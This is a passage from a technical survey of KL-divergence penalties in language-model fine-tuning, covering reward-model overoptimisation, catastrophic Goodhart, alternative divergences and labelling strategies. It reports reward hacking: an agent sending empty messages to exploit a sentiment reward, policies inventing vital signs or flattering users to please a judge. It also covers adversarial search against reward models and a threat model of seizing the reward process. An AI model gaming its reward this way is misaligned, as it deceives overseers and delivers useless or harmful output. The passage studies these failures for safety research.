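All of these limits use the divergence of the whole response. Developers often report an average per token instead, which can look harmlessly small. At 0.05 nats per token, the earlier 200-token response has a total divergence of 10 nats, which allows the probability of the one-in-a-million event to rise as high as 76%. Guaranteeing that this probability stays below 1% requires an average of about 0.0004 nats per token, or about 0.00004 for a 2,000-token response.

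Limits on the ratio weaken even faster, because ratios multiply. If no token may become more than 1.05 times as likely, a 200-token response can still become about 17,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that discards only the worst-scoring tenth of the options at each token allows a ratio of up to (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion, for the whole response. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the weaknesses of quantilizers. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy, but relies on costs being independent.

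Cohen and colleagues tested limits on total KL divergence using Mixtral, an open-weight language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, the original model wrote the student's side, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. Either the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never began to improve. They then built the limit into the network so that the agent could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens, an average of only about 0.04 or 0.08 nats per token.

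The agent learned to send empty messages, and used most of its KL budget early in the conversation to establish that pattern. Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because continuing the pattern added almost nothing to the divergence once it was established.

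## When the reward is wrong

The simulated teacher in the last experiment stayed within its KL budget and earned a high reward, but it was useless as a teacher. To judge the penalty as a safety measure, we have to track how true utility changes as the policy moves away from the base model. The tilted targets in the four-response example have these averages.

| β | KL from the base model, nats | Average reward | Average true utility |
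|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.354 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.631 | 0.47 |
| 1.25 | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 6.59 | 5.86 | −3.83 |

As β falls, reward keeps rising, but true utility peaks at 0.474 when β is about 1.87. In this example, the penalty keeps the fine-tuned model from being worse than the base model only if β is above about 1.25.

The theory doesn't supply the threshold, because the formula for the tilted target contains rewards and base probabilities but no true utilities. If D, the polished fabrication, had a true utility of −40 instead of −4, every policy in the table would stay the same, but β would have to exceed about 7.2 for training to help. A designer who knew enough about D to calculate the threshold could correct D's reward instead.

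### Heavy-tailed error

The reward r is the sum of the true reward V and an error X. Kwa and colleagues find that when X is unknown, whether limiting the KL divergence can secure good outcomes depends on how often X takes extreme values.

A quantity is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, the chance that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than exp(−at). Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

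The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t and a number c. Raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale down the rest to make room. Those responses are each worth at least t, so they add at least c to the average reward. For large t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / P(r > t) ),

where P(r > t) is the base model's chance of exceeding the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises while the gain stays at c or more.

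For instance, we can compare a heavy tail, P(r > t) = 1/t³, with a light one, P(r > t) = exp(−t), when c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the light tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises by about 15 in both heavy-tailed cases and by about 10 in both light-tailed ones. With the light tail, each unit of reward gained requires about one nat of KL divergence wherever the threshold is, but with the heavy tail, raising the threshold to rarer and more extreme scores can make the required divergence negligible.

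This does not increase true utility, V, if V is light-tailed. At any given divergence, the policy with the highest average V is the base model tilted towards V. When V is light-tailed, that average approaches the base model's as the divergence goes to zero. In the limit, the policy has enormous reward but no more true utility than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

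The result applies to language models because a policy that generates one token at a time can produce any probability distribution over complete responses. It also applies to the state-occupancy penalties proposed for agents, as long as they use KL.

This result shows only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every β, so the tilted target doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely drive up both the reward and the divergence, which might still improve true utility.

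Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a fixed KL target like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme the exploits are. If the divergence is fixed, the model can make its exploits more extreme only by exploiting less often or giving worse ordinary responses. Once exploits supply most of the reward, lowering the quality of ordinary responses loses less reward than exploiting less often, so Kwa and colleagues expect true utility to end up near the base model's.

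The problem can also occur without a KL penalty, when a policy samples from the base model and keeps only responses with rewards above a threshold t. Suppose the reward is the sum of the true utility V and an error X. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the kept responses approaches the base model's as t rises, because a very high reward most likely comes from a very large X and an ordinary V.

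### Light-tailed error and independence

The other main theorem is more encouraging. If X and V are light-tailed and independent under the base model, and V has no upper limit, then average true utility grows without limit as β falls to zero. Independence makes the reason easy to see, since

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

The tilt acts on each part separately, so true utility has the same distribution as if the designers had rewarded V with no error at all. (The tails have to be lighter than any exponential for this to work at every β. With a tail like exp(−t), Z becomes infinite once β is 1 or less.)

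If V and X are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the target at β = 1 raises true utility by 1 and reward by 2, at a divergence of 1 nat. At β = 0.1, the gains are 10 and 20. At every β, half of the increase in reward is a real gain in utility and half is error.

However, this theorem gives only weak support for a large penalty, because under its assumptions true utility is always higher at a smaller β. A designer who was sure of those assumptions would want as little penalty as possible. The penalty can be worthwhile only when the reward's error depends on true utility in a harmful way, as in the four-response example, where the whole error falls on the worst response.

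Assuming that errors are merely unbiased isn't enough to replace independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is exact when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and inside that range it has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of V. Even so, the highest rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors, since an error of 6 is far more common than a true utility of 6. Average true utility then approaches 1 as selection gets stronger, instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses, strong selection favours those with V near 1.)

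### The tails of real reward models

Strictly, no reward on real text is heavy-tailed, because there are only finitely many possible responses. Kwa and colleagues accept this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to its maximum. "Infinite reward" then means the highest score any string can get, which may still be far above the score of any sensible response.

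They tested two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked like a bell curve, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores again looked like a bell curve. The second test is more relevant because the theorems concern rewards for text sampled from a base model, and base models don't write random tokens.

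Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

These tests suggest light tails but can't establish them, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Later attacks have been more successful. In one that Zhang and colleagues call TOMPA, a model learns to produce token patterns that a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model scores abnormally highly, even though the text may be nonsense. When they ran this attack with a KL penalty, the rewards had a clearly heavier upper tail than a bell curve. But they measured the tail under the attacking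 policy, and the theorem depends on the tail under the base model.

Kwa and colleagues doubt the assumption that reward errors are independent of true utility more than the assumption that they are light-tailed. Their theorem implies that if both assumptions hold, true utility never falls under stronger optimisation, but earlier experiments had found that it does. They conclude that the errors probably depend on true utility, for example because text that exploits a reward model tends to have features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they tested.

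### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

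The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π‖π0), and a and b for fitted constants, the curves were

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting score at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

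Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score, as the theory predicts, but not the gold score. They compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

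"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" advises against comparing methods by their KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same scores, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another. The experiments also use a gold reward model in place of human judges, so they leave out the errors people make when judging responses.

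Later work has mostly found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Measured by a stronger judge, the policies exploited the training judge to a similar extent at every setting. A larger β might still have helped, as in the four-response example, where only values above 1.25 help.

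The claim that only divergence from the base model matters has held up less well, because how a model is trained can affect its true utility even at the same divergence. Ackermann and colleagues, whose reference resets improved summaries, also tried keeping the original reference and reducing β to β/i in round i, which in theory gives each round the same optimum as resetting. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resetting. Longer rounds between resets also gave a better gold score for a given divergence.

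None of these experiments gives a rule for how large the budget should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, responses have independent bell-curve true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. For a KL budget K, no policy can gain more than

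σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The part with K is the square-root law for bell curves. The other part comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM draws from a bell curve. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more divergence can't raise this limit on the gain, so the budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

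This growth is slow. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the useful budget from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the highest possible gain by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%. The figures for √M and M were 80.3% and 57.1%. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not fine-tune a policy. The formula is also only an upper bound, so it explains why gains level off but not why true utility falls.

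### Bounding the reward

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing it. The simplest repair is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail and so rules out catastrophic Goodhart. In the four-response example, different caps give these average true utilities.

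| Highest reward allowed | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | −0.10 | −3.83 | −4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.99 | −4 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

With a cap of 2, D scores no higher than C, the excellent answer. D then stays rare because it was rare under the base model, and a smaller β is always better. With a cap of 3, D still dominates once β is small enough. A cap of 1 is safe but removes the difference in reward between B and C. The cap works best when designers know how high an honest response can score, which is less than they would need to know to correct D's score.

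A success-or-failure reward has a range of 1, so the earlier limit on the density ratio becomes exp(1/β), as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out for image generators.

Capping the reward is harmful when extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, where profits really are heavy-tailed. If the agent's reward has a cap and a floor, a ruinous loss may lower the reward no more than a large one does.

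It also matters whether designers cap individual rewards or the policy's average reward. If they apply a bounded function only to the average and the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the average enough to bring that function close to its maximum while hardly moving from the base model. Kwa and colleagues conclude that all near-optimal policies then have about the same true utility as the base model.

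### Penalising large density ratios

Another approach keeps the reward and changes the divergence. The χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues used in their occupancy penalty, grows with the density ratio itself and not its logarithm. This gives it a guarantee that KL lacks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any policy,

gain in average reward ≤ σ · √( χ²(π‖π0) ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model. The reward can have a heavy tail as long as its variance is finite. In the earlier heavy-tailed case, the policy that raised the chance of a reward above 1,000 to 1% had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, but its χ² divergence is about 100,000. Moving the threshold to a million lowers the KL divergence further and raises χ² to about 100 million.

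Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy within a χ² budget has a density ratio proportional to r(y) − t for responses with rewards above some threshold t, and zero for the rest. Above the threshold, the ratio therefore grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. The following policies both have a KL divergence of 1.02 nats from the base model.

| Policy in the four-response example | D's density ratio | Share of D | Average reward | Average true utility |
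|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 1 | 188 | 18.8% | 1.78 | −0.10 |
| Straight-line tilt | 16 | 1.6% | 1.29 | 1.13 |

The straight-line tilt's true utility also falls below the base model's, but only when it is more than about 3.5 nats away, compared with 0.39 nats for the exponential tilt. With a large enough budget, it too would produce only D.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They argue that KL regularisation is too weak to stop the policy from overfitting to a limited set of comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to regularise with χ² instead. The result is a kind of pessimism, in which the policy avoids responses that the data barely cover. They prove a guarantee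 for χPO that requires the data to cover only the good policy it is compared with, not every policy that training might consider. The guarantee is of little use if the comparisons contain no examples like those a good policy would produce.

Zhang and colleagues generalise this to the Rényi divergences, which give more weight to large ratios as their order α rises. Above the threshold t, the density ratio is proportional to (r(y) − t) to the power 1/(α − 1), which gives the straight line when α is 2. As α grows, the power approaches zero and the ratio approaches the same value for every response above the threshold, so the policy approaches a quantilizer.

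A fixed Rényi budget provably keeps the average reward finite, even when the reward's tail is heavier than an exponential, provided the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This rules out the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart. However, the bound applies to the flawed reward and doesn't guarantee anything about true utility. It is also loose, because it allows some gain even at a budget of zero, where the policy is the base model and the gain must be zero.

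The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model and used a stronger one to provide the gold score. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserved the ranking of responses but gave extreme scores far more influence. The gold score rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with penalties of order 2 to 10. The TOMPA attack produced a similar contrast between the KL penalty and penalties of orders 2 and 4, with a different reward model as an independent check.

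Part of this difference may come from the strength of the penalties. All the runs used β = 1, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two models, so the higher orders restrained the policy more. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show more clearly whether the shape of the penalty matters. Because the rewards were artificial, the runs also show only what would happen if reward models had very heavy tails, not whether they do.

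### Correcting the reward before training

More human judgements can help too, if they cover the right responses. A common practice is to train the policy for a while, collect judgements of its new responses, refit the reward model, and repeat. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run into k rounds raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. Each round requires new labels and another training run.

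Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which responses experts should label before training begins. Labelling the base model's responses is inefficient, since even a sample of 500 would probably not include D. Sampling from the tilted target at β = 1 works much better, because ten responses would include D about 88% of the time. If the designers then corrected D's reward to −4, the average true utility at β = 1 would rise from −0.10 to 0.81.

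In envelope sampling, the designers start with a cheap judge and assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of it. Each reward within that distance has its own tilted target. For every response, the designers take the highest probability that any of these targets gives it, then rescale the results to sum to one. Experts label samples from the resulting distribution, called the envelope.

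The justification is a bound on regret, the amount by which the final policy falls short of the best possible penalised objective under the true reward. In the notation used here, regret is at most

(1/(2β)) · C · (variance of the remaining reward error among labelled responses),

where C is the largest factor by which any of the possible targets exceeds the labelling distribution. The envelope makes C as small as it can be. In practice, designers can train a model against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and accept each sample with a probability that favours its less likely responses.

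In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a larger Qwen model judged how complete they were. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, including invented ones. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labelled only eight notes, and another model used those labels to revise the judge's instructions.

| Training | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the stronger model |
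|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised using base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised using envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the resulting notes were hardly better than those of the untrained model.

The other experiment tested flattery. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Tilting the model towards the judge's preferences raised its error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the base model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, but the same number of labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. The test had only two possible answers per question and calculated the tilt exactly, so it measured the effect of choosing which answers to label without the complications of training.

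Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the judge. Their analysis also assumes that training reaches the exact tilted target, and the method relies on experts recognising bad responses. If D fooled the expert as well as the judge, the expert's label would only confirm its reward of 6.

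## When the base model is only an approximation

Even with a corrected reward, the penalty still holds the policy close to the base model, π0, which only imitates the trusted policy, τ. To guarantee that the fine-tuned model, π, won't do what careful writers would never do, designers need KL(π‖τ) to be small, but the penalty limits KL(π‖π0).

### What pretraining controls

A language model learns from text by minimising its log loss, the average of −log π0(y) over the training text. If that text comes from τ, then

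average log loss = entropy of τ + KL(τ‖π0).

The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so pretraining lowers KL(τ‖π0), but the guarantee requires the trusted policy τ in the second position. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) explains why learners settle for the wrong direction. They can evaluate KL(expert‖policy) from demonstrations, but evaluating KL(policy‖expert) requires the expert policy itself, which they don't have.

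The divergence that designers need is related to the penalty by

KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π0) + E[ log( π0(y)/τ(y) ) ],

with the average taken under the policy. The last term measures how far the base model overestimates the responses that the policy writes. Pretraining tests the same ratio only on responses that trusted people write, and fine-tuning can move the policy to responses that they almost never write.

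In the four-response example, suppose careful writers (the trusted policy, τ) produce D, the polished fabrication, once in a billion responses, and write A, B and C in the same proportions as the base model. The base model's probability for D, 0.001, is a million times too high. This error would barely affect the pretraining loss, because KL(τ‖π0) is only 0.001 nats per response. The tilted target at β = 1 is 1.02 nats from the base model but 3.62 nats from the trusted policy. If designers could tilt the trusted policy instead, with the same reward and β, D would appear about once in 4.3 million responses rather than 18.8% of the time, and average true utility would be 0.81 rather than −0.10.

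### No triangle inequality

With ordinary distances, two short steps can't add up to a long one. KL divergence has no such rule, as Cohen and colleagues prove with a choice between two actions. The trusted policy never takes one of them, while the base model and the fine-tuned policy both take it with the same small probability, say 0.5%. Then

- KL(π‖π0) = 0, because the two are identical;
- KL(τ‖π0) = −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats;
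- KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because π sometimes does what τ never does.

The construction works however small we require the two known divergences to be. An infinite divergence isn't necessarily a disaster, since this policy takes the action only once in 200 times. But by the earlier limit on event probabilities, a policy with a KL budget of 1 nat could take it 30% of the time.

Tokenisation provides a literal example. Most texts can be split into tokens in several ways, but a tokeniser always uses one, the canonical one, to prepare training data. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models still give every non-canonical token string some probability. A policy that wrote such strings would have an infinite KL divergence from the source of the training data but a finite one from the base model. This is harmless in itself, because the text reads the same.

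### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would not fully solve the problem, because a careful learner can't be sure what people would do in a situation they have never faced.

The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Trusted people take the first actions in a long record of actions and observations, and the imitator predicts how the record continues. It considers every program that could make this prediction and gives each a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicted the record so far, and takes the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

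The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it or, for an event, recognises it. Elaborate behaviour can have low complexity. For example, a program that searches for the moves that win a game and plays them is short, whatever those moves are.

The theorem concerns an event that has just happened for the first time. Its proof runs as follows.

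1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Write an altered version that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and from then on predicts the actions of a policy found by searching for a high reward.
2. The altered version needs extra code to recognise the event, compute the reward, know what score the search must beat, and run the search. The extra length is at most Δ = K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + d bits, where d is a constant.
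3. The altered program's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Because the event is new, both programs predicted the whole record identically. The data can't have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. This holds for every program, so the altered ones together have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator must give any future sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

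The log of the density ratio therefore never exceeds Δ bits, and neither does the KL divergence from the reward-seeking policy to the imitator. (The published theorem divides the sum by log 2, which is inconsistent with the proof if the logarithm is natural. The proof gives Δ bits, or 0.693 · Δ nats.)

K(reward) is small when the reward is a plain sum of numbers the agent receives. K(target) is the complexity of a single number, the product of the score to beat and the probability the imitator gave to the record so far. Any score below the maximum works, so it is often possible to choose a score that makes the product short to write down, though this may reduce the reward. According to Cohen and colleagues, d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

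The limit covers everything the agent does after the event, so the KL divergence from switching stays within it however many steps follow. If training finds the best policy allowed by a KL budget of more than Δ bits, that policy must score at least as well as the reward-seeking policy. If training uses a KL penalty instead and finds the best policy under it, that policy's score can fall short of the reward-seeking policy's by at most β · 0.693 · Δ.

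Nobody has calculated Δ for a real agent. If it were 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of code, it would be 693 nats. Developers have allowed only 10 or so nats for a short reply, so the theorem doesn't show that such a strict limit fails. But at 0.05 nats per token, a long-running agent's total allowance reaches 693 nats after about 14,000 tokens, and the agent can leave it unused by imitating the base model until something new happens.

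The amount of training data doesn't appear in the limit. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "the record has reached step T". However long the record already is, some later T has a very short description, such as a large power of ten. That step may be very far off, so the result has little bearing on an agent that works for an afternoon. But simple new events are more common in everyday life, such as the first day of a new year for any model whose training data stops before it.

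The theorem shows that near-maximal reward is attainable, but not that pursuing it is harmful. To reach that further conclusion, Cohen and colleagues assume a setting in which only unsafe strategies, such as taking control of the process that sets the reward, achieve near-maximal reward permanently. Someone who thinks the highest-scoring behaviour is usually benign can accept the theorem without being worried by it.

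### The silent teacher

The experiment with the simulated teacher tested this argument on a real model, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply between 0 and 1. If the teacher said nothing, the student tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply scored 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies in the episode. With 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more.

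Cohen and colleagues did three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget. They discarded one 10-nat run because the agent had learned to collect much less reward than in the others. Discarding it is defensible in a study of the effects of successful optimisation, but it leaves only three runs at each budget. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
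|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. The judge is a weak model by today's standards, but readers can see the difference in the published transcripts, where the teacher answers a student's remarks with blank lines.

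It is harder to establish whether the agent moved further from the *trusted* policy than from the base model. Cohen and colleagues guess that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the data. They reason that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and that a teacher who keeps saying nothing is surely rarer than that in real conversations. This works if the teacher stays silent in nearly all of the agent's conversations. If the teacher did so in only half, such silence would have to be rarer than about one in two billion real conversations to force a divergence of 10 nats. Mixtral also learned from text written or copied by many people and programs, and transcripts with missing lines may be more common in that text than silent teachers are in classrooms.

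They acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested. In the theory, reward-maximising behaviour is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it is simple for unrelated reasons. They also say that both the base model and the fine-tuning were too weak to validate the theory directly. The runs do support the claim that a policy can redirect a base model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, and stay there with little further KL penalty.

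### From an ideal imitator to real language models

No language model performs Solomonoff induction, which Cohen and colleagues call the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction is extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure in that case should make designers wary of learners that become more careful and open-minded. They also mention Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs.

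*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical survey, is more sceptical of that link. Any real predictor corresponds to some computable measure of description length, so even a network with a clear bias towards simplicity may not share the theory's bias. On this account, identifying a network's particular bias is only a starting point for explaining how it generalises.

Much of the argument holds without Solomonoff induction. If an imitator assigns probability s to people starting to behave in some particular way, a policy can behave that way with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most −ln s nats. The theory of short programs shows that s isn't tiny for simple behaviour, but for a neural network s would have to be measured.

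There is some evidence that networks favour simple continuations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) tested versions of GPT-2 on strings of ten binary digits. Even randomly initialised networks favoured low-complexity strings. Pretraining strengthened this preference, and it was stronger still in larger and better pretrained networks. Ten-digit strings are much simpler than an agent's plans, but the trend doesn't suggest that scale removes the problem.

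*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tests more directly how accurate a model's probabilities are for rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers built a language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a GPT-2-sized network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn. They then trained other networks on a million samples of that output and compared these networks' probabilities with the original network's on 500,000 new samples.

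The learners underestimated the probability of sentences from the language, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. To find which strings received too much probability instead, LeBrun and colleagues altered sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, and found that the learners overestimated the probability of the altered versions. Training on 30 million samples reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off.

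The penalty is too large for good text that the base model underestimates and too small for malformed text that it overestimates. In the second case, the last term in the formula for KL(π‖τ) is positive, so a policy can move further from the trusted policy than the penalty indicates. The networks were small, and the artificial language came from a network of the same kind as the learners, which should have made it easier to learn than English.

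Larger and newer models have a related fault. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that base models' uncertainty about the next token kept rising as they generated text, whereas the average surprise per token in human text stays about constant. Earlier work links this rise to more errors. The suggested cause is that a model occasionally picks a token it has rarely seen, can't predict well what should follow, and drifts further with each step.

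The study covered four families of models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. On average, a model ten times larger had only about 11% less of this error for encyclopedia articles and stories, but roughly half as much for programming problems. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the supply of rare items. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common item falls as 1/i^a, the chance of producing an item seen only once in *m* training examples shrinks as m^(1/a − 1). For prose, *a* is close to 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data hardly helps. For code, *a* is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33.

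This drift differs from the silent teacher case, where the base model's prediction of continued silence became *more* certain. In both cases, though, an unusual opening led to predictions that no longer resembled what people do. Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers uncertainty, and that the largest tuned models now have too little. The base model in fine-tuning has usually had some training of this sort, so its errors may differ from those of a purely pretrained model.

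### Checking the base model's probabilities

Designers can't find such errors by plain sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample of n almost never contains an output much rarer than one in n, so the estimated probability is zero whether the true figure is 10^−10 or 10^−20. A policy that always produced that output would have a KL divergence from the base model of 23 nats in the first case and 46 in the second.

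Better methods exist for moderately rare outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers made unsafe versions of a model, sampled harmful responses from them, and reweighted the results to estimate how often the original model would produce such responses. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where plain sampling would usually find nothing. Much rarer outputs are still hard to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method, which searches for inputs that trigger a chosen output, often finds none for the rarest outputs and so returns an estimate of zero.

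All of these methods estimate the model's probabilities. To find the overestimates, designers would also need the trusted policy's probabilities, and they can't collect a billion answers from careful writers to estimate them.

A text's probability is not a reliable measure of its quality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability helps identify the grammatical sentence when the two differ only slightly in meaning, but it separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are unrelated. An odd but correct sentence can be less likely than a common one with a mistake in it. This would be true even of a perfect model of human text, because how likely people are to write a sentence also depends on things other than grammar.

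### Base models that are too sure

A base model can also err by ruling out too much. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated robots, which choose continuous movements instead of tokens. Developers commonly fit a network that outputs a bell curve over movements, with a mean and standard deviation for each situation, then use it as the base policy in KL-penalised training.

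Rudner and colleagues found that the network's standard deviation collapsed towards zero in situations far from the demonstrations. It was lowest where the network had no data, which is where one would expect it to grow.

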